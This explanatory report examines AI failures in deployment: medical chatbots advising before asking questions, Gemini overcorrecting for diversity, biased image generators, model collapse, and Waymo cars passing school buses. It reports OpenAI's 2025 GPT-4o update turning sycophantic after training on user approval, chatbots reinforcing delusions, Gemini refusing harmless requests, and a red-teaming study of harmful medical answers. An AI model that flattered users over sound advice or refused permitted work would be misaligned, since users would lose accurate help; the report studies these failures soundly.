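Newer models don't always ask questions before giving advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented cases that began with a vague message. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered any question. One patient, who wrote that they were vomiting and suspected food poisoning, had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. None of the models asked this patient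 about long-term illness or medication. When the researchers instructed the models to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The test used only four cases, each run once per model, so it shows that the problem still occurs but not how often.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer health questions, seemed to do badly even with complete information. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 52% of its answers to clear emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use, in which people answer follow-up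 questions.

The objection has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52% comes from only four cases, each in 16 variations. They gave the basic versions of the four cases to six other recent models and changed the format:

| Format | Answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
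| Original test, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answered in free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style, answered with a letter | 21% |

All of the free-text answers counted as errors told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring scale treated as too slow. Many free-text answers also made the urgency depend on something for the patient to check or report. Such an answer may be safe if the patient does so and dangerous if not, and a test without patients cannot show which will happen.

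Researchers need to repeat the comparison with people to find out whether newer models have narrowed the Oxford gap. Veeva's clinical trial directory lists a randomised trial in China that compares people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine, and with DeepSeek alone.

### An update that rewarded agreement

Companies change chatbots while people are using them, so a new fault can reach everyone within days, whereas the diagnostic models in the earlier cases stayed the same until somebody chose to replace or refit them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it gave answers that pleased users in place of good advice. It flattered them and encouraged anger and rash decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

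OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. In the last stage of training, each answer gets a score, called the reward, which combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

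A simple model shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Let $w$ be the weight on user approval, so that the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{quality}} + w\,r_{\text{approval}}.$$

Suppose a user with chest pain hopes that it is only stress. A reply that urges a check-up scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a reassuring reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the training reward gives approval a weight of $w$ and quality a weight of $1-w$, the cautious reply gets the higher reward as long as $w$ is below about 0.44. If $w$ starts at 0.20 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.15, training still favours the cautious reply after either change alone. Both together raise $w$ to 0.50, and training then favours the reassuring reply.

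User approval works like a shortcut here. It often accompanies a good answer, but a model can also get it by agreeing with the user. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

OpenAI's tests failed to stop the update partly because none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had added to training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were misleading. The COVID-19 researchers had the same problem when their test X-rays contained the same side markers as their training X-rays. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the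 company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day. The company could correct the fault for everyone at once, whereas each hospital had to decide what to do about Epic's sepsis alarm. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

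### Failures that come and go

Updates also make it hard to know how long a test result remains valid. At a workshop in August 2024, 46 clinicians and technical researchers looked for realistic medical prompts that led four models to give harmful answers, and found 32. Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, retried the prompts two to four months later. Many of the failures did not recur, in some cases even on the model that first produced them. Updates may have fixed some, but chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single retest cannot show whether a changed answer is due to an update or to chance.

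Newer versions of a chatbot can be better or worse. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants tested how chatbots responded to users with delusions. They noted that GPT-4o sometimes reinforced the delusions, while GPT-5 referred users to help sooner. But GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's test with missing charts. Researchers who use the same model name may also be testing different models. Hua and colleagues used "chat-latest", a label that OpenAI can attach to a different model at any time.

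On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. The states have yet to prove these claims. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that it will keep adding safeguards with the help of experts.

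## Image generators and the faces they give to surgeons and other workers

When people ask an image generator for a picture of a surgeon without specifying details such as sex, age and skin colour, the generator has to fill them in. In a study in *JAMA Surgery*, Ali and colleagues compared the surgeons that three popular generators depicted in May 2023 with real surgeons in the United States.

### Portraits of surgeons

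The researchers prompted each generator with "a photo of the face of a" followed by one of eight surgical specialties. They made 100 images per specialty with each generator, 2,400 in total, and seven reviewers classified the people in them. The comparison figures cover fully trained surgeons and trainees separately.

| | Women | Not white |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained surgeons | 14.7% | 22.8% |
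| Trainee surgeons | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| DALL-E 2 | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0.5% |

The surgeons in DALL-E 2's images nearly matched real, fully trained surgeons in race and sex, while the other two generators showed surgeons almost only as white men. Adding Nigeria or China to the prompt increased the share of non-white surgeons, but not the share of women.

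DALL-E 2's result probably came from an adjustment OpenAI had made. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company added a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender. Ali and colleagues could not switch the technique off, so their study does not prove that it caused the result.

The close match was probably also lucky, because OpenAI wanted its images to reflect the world's population, about half of which is female, and not the population of surgeons. Suppose a generator normally shows 2% women, and its developers secretly add "man" or "woman", with equal probability, to 29% of prompts. The share of women then rises to 16%. If they add one of these words to every prompt, it rises to 50%.

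### How a generator learns what a surgeon looks like

An image generator learns which pictures go with which words. If most photographs captioned "surgeon" show men, a generator that has learned its training data perfectly will mostly produce men when asked for a surgeon. This differs from the shortcuts in chest X-ray models, which used the lettering on a film instead of the evidence in the lungs. People object to the generator's pictures for reasons other than a failure to learn its training data.

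Developers can also skew the data by accident. Before training DALL-E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. In a test with a smaller generator, the prompt "a ceo" produced more men than women before filtering and almost only men afterwards. The overall cut is too small to explain this change, since it would turn an even split into 48% women and 52% men. The filter may have removed far more women from pictures of business people in particular, or the generator may have exaggerated a small difference. OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance in the captions by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had removed too often.

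The way a generator produces a picture can exaggerate whatever is most common. At each step, many generators predict the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the user's description and once without it, and then amplify the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x,c) - \epsilon(x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished picture, $c$ is the description and $w$ is a setting called the guidance scale. A value of 1 gives the prediction the generator learned for that description. Higher values make pictures fit the description more closely, but also make them more typical of it. In an idealised version, the odds that the picture shows a woman are

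$$O_{\text{output}} = O_{\text{all}}\left(\frac{O_{\text{engineer}}}{O_{\text{all}}}\right)^{w},$$

where $O_{\text{all}}$ is the odds for all portraits in the training data and $O_{\text{engineer}}$ the odds for portraits of engineers. If half of all portraits but only a quarter of those of engineers show women, these odds are 1 and 1/3. With $w=2$, the output odds are 1/9, so only 10% of the generated engineers are women. Real generators follow this rule only loosely.

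### Prompts that differ from captions

A drop from 25% to 10% can also occur without any exaggeration. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, use these very percentages for engineers to show how. For every 100 training photographs of engineers, the figures work out as follows:

| Caption | Photographs | Showing women |
|---|---|---|
| States the person's gender | 50 | 20 (40%) |
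| Does not state it | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| All captions | 100 | 25 (25%) |

A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the captions in the second row, so a generator that faithfully copies the photographs with those captions will show 10% women. The two kinds of caption differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

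To measure how much of the apparent exaggeration this explains, Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations and four prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, the exaggeration is

$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|.$$

For the engineers, $A$ is 15 points when $T$ includes all the captions and zero when it includes only those that do not state gender. The averages across occupations were:

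| Training images and prompts compared | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions worded like the prompts that do not state gender | 4.35 points |
| All captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure understates the exaggeration, because many of those prompts stated the person's gender and the generator followed them. When the researchers used only captions without a stated gender, the exaggeration was 2.05 points. This is still small, which suggests that sampling contributed much less than the wording of the prompts. But captions often contain other clues to gender, such as clothing, that leave the generator less to fill in. Part of the 4.35 points for ordinary prompts remains unexplained.

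People write prompts differently from training captions, which creates a dataset shift in the inputs. This shift, rather than the guidance settings, explains much of the skew, but users who ask for an engineer still get mostly men. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts.

### Google's overcorrection

In February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini app that could generate pictures of people, and paused it about three weeks later. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the company's explanation. Google wanted users who asked for football players or someone walking a dog to see people of more than one ethnicity, so it tuned the feature to show a range. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in particular historical settings. The model had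 also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

A correction designed for vague prompts therefore also affected specific ones, where the prompt or the historical record already determined what the people should look like. This too was a kind of dataset shift, because users' requests differed from those Google had in mind. Raghavan, a senior vice president at the company, does not describe how the tuning worked or how often it went wrong.

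A generator can overcorrect for one kind of prompt and undercorrect for another. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* compares images from July and August 2024 with the actual workforce of adult critical care doctors, 27.3% of whom were women. Women made up 78.3% of the doctors in DALL-E 3's images, 19.7% in Stable Diffusion's and 9.3% in Midjourney's. Yet OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a test with a wider range of prompts, each for an image of one person, in which DALL-E 3 showed only 14% women.

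The same document includes a test for Gemini's mistake, using prompts such as "the founding fathers" that should produce no variety. The people had the expected characteristics 92% of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97% with its successor, GPT-4o's image generator. The newer generator also showed more women in response to vague prompts (21%, compared with 14%), so a generator can produce more variety without becoming less historically accurate.

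### Tests from 2025 and 2026

But GPT-4o's images varied more for some prompts than for others. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, and for 54% of the prompts about one person, all 20 images showed the same gender. If each image had a 21% chance of showing a woman, whatever the prompt, this would have happened for only about 1% of prompts ($0.79^{20}$). So an average over many prompts can hide jobs for which the generator shows almost only men or almost only women.

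Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial generators from eight companies in July and August 2025. Each received 75 prompts, split equally among jobs held mostly by men, jobs held mostly by women and jobs with no strong link to either.

| Jobs | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly held by men | 81.1% | 93.0% |
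| Mostly held by women | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| Not linked to either | 49.8% | 68.3% |

Contreras, whose company sells the testing tool, concludes that the generators exaggerate stereotypes. The table supports this for men's jobs but not for women's jobs, where the images showed slightly more men than the workforce has. The images overrepresented men in all three groups.

Newer versions of an image generator are not always closer to reality. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 77.0% of the people in the oldest version's images, then 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1% in the later ones. The newest version did better on teachers and social workers but worse on pilots, 98% of whom it showed as men. Women make up 48% of American scientists, but 1% to 18% of those in the images, depending on the version.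 Software classified the faces, and its labels matched a human reviewer's on 48 of 50. Gupta and Brown ran every version at the same low resolution, which may not suit the newer ones.

Prompts that do not mention a job can produce even stronger patterns. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images in January 2026 from four near-synonyms for a person. GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 93.7% women. About 96% of the people in each model's images were white. With GPT Image 1.5, the share of men was 99% for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone".

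OpenAI's latest generators are harder to assess. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) both give results on violent, sexual and other prohibited images, but neither reports the gender or race of the people the generators show.

### What counts as an error

A chest X-ray shows a patient who either has pneumonia or does not. A portrait of an imaginary surgeon has no such answer, so researchers must choose a standard before they can call a set of portraits wrong. The choice changes which generator looks best. For four of the generators that Contreras tested, the table shows the percentage of men in each group of jobs and how far these percentages are, on average, from two standards:

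| | Men's jobs | Women's jobs | Other jobs | Average distance from the workforce | Average distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96% | 16% | 44% | 7 points | 29 points |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 4% | 40% | 13 points | 34 points |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 37.5% | 44% | 14 points | 11 points |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 16% | 88% | 18 points | 39 points |

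Of the four generators, Nova Canvas comes closest to equal numbers of men and women, and Imagen 4 comes closest to matching the workforce. A generator that matched the workforce would still be 21 points from equal shares. Each percentage is based on about 25 images, so small differences mean little.

The workforce that generated images are compared with can be defined in several ways. DALL-E 2 matched the share of women among fully trained surgeons but showed less than half the share among trainees. *Generative AI in Medicine* makes the same comparison for 19 medical specialties, and found that generated images showed too few women in 6 of them relative to practising doctors, but in 12 relative to doctors in training. Gupta and Brown's figure for cleaners, 46% women, combines janitors (about 29%) with housekeepers (about 89%), and a prompt for "a cleaner" could mean either.

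Both standards also apply only to sets of images. For a single portrait, a developer might instead reward a match with a randomly chosen surgeon. Since 14.7% of fully trained surgeons are women, a generator that always shows a man would match 85% of the time. One that shows women at the true rate would match only

$$0.853^2 + 0.147^2 \approx 75\%$$

of the time. Scoring pictures one by one would therefore reward the generator that erased women altogether.

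A third standard is what the user wants. It is clear when someone asks for a Black teacher or a historical figure, and Gemini's pictures did not meet it. It is much less helpful for vague requests. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found in *BAFIS* that established measures of bias only partly agreed with users' ratings. OpenAI writes that its figures do not imply a single "correct" balance, and it hopes eventually to adapt vague requests to the user's location.

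Despite these disagreements, some results fall short by every standard. Women made up 0% of Midjourney's surgeons, which is too low whether the comparison is with trained surgeons, trainees or an equal split, and would not satisfy a user who wants a typical range of surgeons either.

### Training on generated pictures

Generated pictures end up on the web, where developers collect training data. A generator can therefore help cause the shift that affects its successors, much as a hospital alarm can change the records used to refit it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when each new model learns from the previous one's output, rare content disappears first and the output eventually loses most of its variety. They call this *model collapse*.

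Chance alone can start this process. Suppose a group makes up 1% of portraits, and a new generator learns only from 100 pictures made by an accurate older one. The probability that none of them shows the group is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If that happens, later generators have no examples of the group to learn from. With millions of pictures, only very rare features are likely to vanish this way.

The danger depends heavily on whether developers discard the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed a simple linear model. When new data replaced the old each time, the error caused by noise after $n$ rounds was $n$ times that of the first round. When the new data were added to everything collected before, the error never exceeded

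$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times that of the first round. They also trained small generators on photographs of celebrities. Replacing the photographs with generated faces led towards a single type of face. Keeping them slowed the loss considerably, though details such as glasses still became rarer.

However, this guarantee covers random error, and a generator that exaggerates adds the same error every time. Suppose that 15% of the original portraits of surgeons show women, and that each generator exaggerates according to the guidance formula, with $w=1.5$ and equal numbers of men and women among all portraits:

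| Women in the output of | Trained only on the previous output | Trained half on the original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First generator (original photographs only) | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Second generator | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Third generator | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Much later generators | Almost 0% | 3.0% |

Keeping the original photographs prevents women from disappearing but does not bring their share back to 15%. Real generators do not yet show this decline, at least for gender. The newest of the four Stable Diffusion versions that Gupta and Brown tested showed the fewest men.

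### Relying too much on a generated picture

A person relies too much on an image generator if they treat a set of its portraits as evidence of who surgeons are. Using one portrait of a male surgeon on a poster is different from accepting a wrong diagnosis, because many surgeons are men and the user has not accepted anything false. In the closest experiment, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault et al., 2024) found that people who used a search engine to look for images of occupations afterwards held more gender-biased beliefs than people who searched for text. Generated pictures may have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test them.

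Image generators can get both the anatomy and the patients wrong in medical pictures. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* describes a test in which reviewers judged 80.8% of 110 DALL-E 3 images of normal and malformed hearts to be anatomically incorrect or invented. A student who learned from these images would be relying too much on the generator. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* reports that 9,060 generated images of patients with 29 diseases did not match the sex, age and ethnicity of real patients.

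Such errors could spread further if developers used generated images to train diagnostic models. Patient Care Online's *AI-generated dermatologic images show poor diagnostic accuracy, underrepresent skin of color* reports a study in which two dermatology residents judged whether generated images showed the intended skin disease. Only 22% of ChatGPT-4o's images did, and only 6% showed dark skin. At that rate, a developer who requested 1,000 images of a disease and trusted the labels would train a model on about 780 that did not clearly show it.

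Generators built for medicine can do much better. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained generators on real medical images, then added the generated images to the real ones used to train classifiers. This made classifiers for skin disease, chest X-rays and tissue images more accurate in new settings and narrowed gaps between groups of patients. The researchers tested the classifiers on real images, so mistakes in the generated ones could not inflate the scores.

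## Driverless taxis that passed stopped school buses

A driverless taxi acts on its own output, unlike a chatbot or an image generator. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In autumn 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and they kept doing so after Waymo updated the software in every affected car.

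A stopped American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped.

### From an incident in Atlanta to a recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an evaluation on October 17. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

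The school district in Austin, Texas, already had cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), the district's lawyers wrote that the cameras had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026).

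Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The recall took no cars off the road, because Waymo had already installed a software update between November 5 and 17. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has features to keep cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. The November update made the car put staying stopped ahead of clearing the way.

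This account is specific and plausible, but it does not cover every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 passes in Austin alone. The other passes may have had a different cause, or may not have led to citations by then. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any from May itself would predate the release that Waymo blames.

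### Incidents after the fix

The district wrote that five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo assured it on November 5 that updates were in place. This is weak evidence that the fix failed, because the installation took until November 17, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

Later incidents are harder to excuse. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that two or three more violations followed, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January. A parking lot has no through traffic and no children crossing, so the test may have left out whatever was causing the violations on real streets.

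On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's public count suggests the opposite, since at least 16 of its 24 passes were known by November 18, 2025. NHTSA must therefore have counted many incidents that are not in Austin's count, or left out some of the early ones. Outsiders cannot check which, because the agency is keeping its total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

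St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Cameras in Austin would probably have caught the cars if they were still passing buses there every week, so the claim is some evidence of progress. But the period includes the summer holidays, and in cities without such cameras, a citation depends on someone noticing the car.

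### What happened on January 12, 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the best-documented incident. The NTSB is a federal agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is based partly on video.

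At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was picking up students on an Austin street with two lanes in each direction and no central barrier. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to *remote assistance*, a service in which people elsewhere give a driverless car information or advice without driving it. While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

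Here the software acted on a person's mistake, the reverse of the earlier medical cases. The car had stopped correctly and would have stayed within the law by staying put, but its software treated the agent's wrong answer as permission to go. The NTSB has not said why the agent gave that answer, what the agent could see on the screen, or what the software's level of confidence was before it sent the question.

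A calculation shows why a car should not always defer to a person, even a reliable one. Suppose that the software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the car's, then after a "No" the odds become

$$9 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.47,$$

or a probability of about 32%. The agent has made it more likely than not that the signals are off, but there is still nearly a one-in-three chance that children are boarding. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting behind an idle one, the car should go only when that probability is below about 1%. To bring it down that far, agents would have to be wrong less than once in 900 answers. A safer design would let a "Yes" hold the car in place but require the car's own sensors to agree before a "No" could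 release it.

### Three possible causes

No agency has yet established the cause of the school bus incidents. The NTSB's investigation is still open, and NHTSA's query is meant to find out why incidents continued after the update. The possible explanations correspond to different failures, and the cars' records could tell them apart:

| Cause | What went wrong | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
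| Dataset shift | The bus, its lights or the street differed from the training data, and the software misread them | Failures concentrated on certain bus models, street layouts or light conditions |
| Rule error | The software recognised the bus and its signals but gave another goal priority | Correct recognition, then a decision to go |
| Supervision error | A remote agent gave a wrong answer, or the software gave it too much weight | A question, a wrong answer, and the car moving off |

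In the recall report, Waymo describes a rule error triggered by a change in the prediction method. The report does not say whether that method is a trained model, so the underlying cause could be a learned mistake. The January 12 incident looks like a supervision error, possibly with a recognition problem as well, since the software had to request help. If so, the November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented that incident. The fix did not necessarily fail just because most of the incidents happened after it, since several faults can cause the same illegal pass.

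The cars may also have learned a shortcut. Austin's transport director said that they treat a school bus like a stop sign. A driver can go after stopping at a sign on a post, but must wait when the same red octagon is on a bus. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he would expect a system that learns to drive entirely from examples to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules. He adds that he does not know whether this caused the incidents.

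NHTSA has asked Waymo for the evidence that would show which of these explanations is right. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires video of each incident, recordings of any remote assistance, and an explanation of the software's decisions.

### Cruise's crash into an articulated bus

An earlier crash is a clearer example of trouble with unusual inputs. On March 23, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 10 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible middle.

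Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, explained the cause in a company blog post the following month. The car first detected both sections of the bus and correctly treated them as connected, so it predicted that the rear would follow the front. Then the bus pulled out ahead, and the rear section hid the front one. The software kept reacting to the predicted position of the hidden front section, even though the rear section was visibly slowing, so the car braked too late. Cruise found no other crash of this kind in its records, updated the software within days and recalled 300 vehicles.

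Dataset shift is more likely here than in the school bus cases. The car failed because an uncommon vehicle moved in an uncommon way, while no remote worker gave a wrong answer and no traffic rule was in doubt. But dataset shift is not certain, because software that relies on a prediction about something hidden over a measurement of something visible has a design fault, and training on more examples of articulated buses might only have masked it. Researchers could settle such a question for storms by retraining the model, but Vogt's explanation rests on a reconstruction of one crash.

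### The San Francisco power cut

Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, but driverless cars in the same fleet can make the same mistake at the same time, because they run nearly the same software and may depend on the same remote staff. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

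Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. In a blog post a few days later, it explained that its cars treat them as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars could handle each junction on its own, but they had not faced so many dark lights at once before, and the requests came in faster than the agents could answer them.

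An invented example shows how quickly such a service can fail. Suppose that 1,000 cars share 25 agents, who take 30 seconds over each answer and so can give 3,000 answers an hour. On a normal day, each car needs an answer after every 30 minutes of driving, and the agents easily keep up. In a power cut, each car needs one after every 7.5 minutes of driving. The cars now need about 7,500 answers an hour, but the agents can still give only 3,000, so each car gets one every 20 minutes on average. It drives for 7.5 of those minutes and stands still for 12.5, which means that about 625 of the 1,000 cars are blocking the road at any moment. Human drivers would also be slow at the same junctions, but they would not have to wait for an agent.

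Shared software causes the same problem without a power cut. A later Waymo recall, over standing water on roads, covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Another followed in June 2026, after cars on freeways had failed to recognise construction zones or had prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes (NHTSA, 2026). Sharing software also means that a repair reaches every car. Waymo took 18 days from deciding on the first school bus update to installing it across the fleet, faster than any company could retrain thousands of human drivers.

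### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's overall safety record is good despite these failures. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Waymo's driverless system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and, at two million miles a week, would have passed 200 million by mid-2026 even if the fleet had stopped growing.

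Waymo's researchers published the comparison behind such claims, covering the first 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies with automated vehicles. For human drivers, they used police records and estimates of the miles driven in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance, and 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%.

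The two sources record crashes differently. The city of Austin recorded two crashes involving a self-driving car in 2024, while the Texas Tribune (2026) counted nearly two dozen in NHTSA's data for the city that year. Companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers never mention to the police, so comparing all crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. Kusano and colleagues limited this problem by comparing crashes of similar severity and adjusting the human figures for unreported injuries.

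Other choices favour Waymo. The human average includes drunk or exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so beating it is easier than beating a sober driver in a new car. All the authors worked for Waymo, although others can check the crash reports they used.

Even 200 million miles are too few to say much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as that would be expected to have 2.4 deaths in 200 million miles, and would have none at all with a probability of about

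$$e^{-2.4} \approx 9\%.$$

A fleet only half as dangerous would still have two or more deaths about a third of the time.

Another objection, from Koopman, is that if the school bus behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, the safe miles before then were driven by different software and did not predict it. Waymo itself blames a release from that August, which supports him. The crash record still counts as evidence, since most of what a car does probably changes little from one release to the next, but it is least informative about whatever an update has just changed.

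The crash record also leaves out the school bus incidents. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault that led to its recall, so its crash rate would have been the same if its cars had stopped for every bus. Average scores similarly hid the weather model's failure on strong cyclones. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, but no school bus was involved. She ran out from behind a parked vehicle and had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her.

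It is uncertain how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers at stopping for school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 190 in each week of school. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week, about 0.8% of the total. That would make them as bad as the average driver if they made up 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and ten times worse if they made up 0.08%. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to work out the rate.

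## Drivers who supervise a car that steers itself

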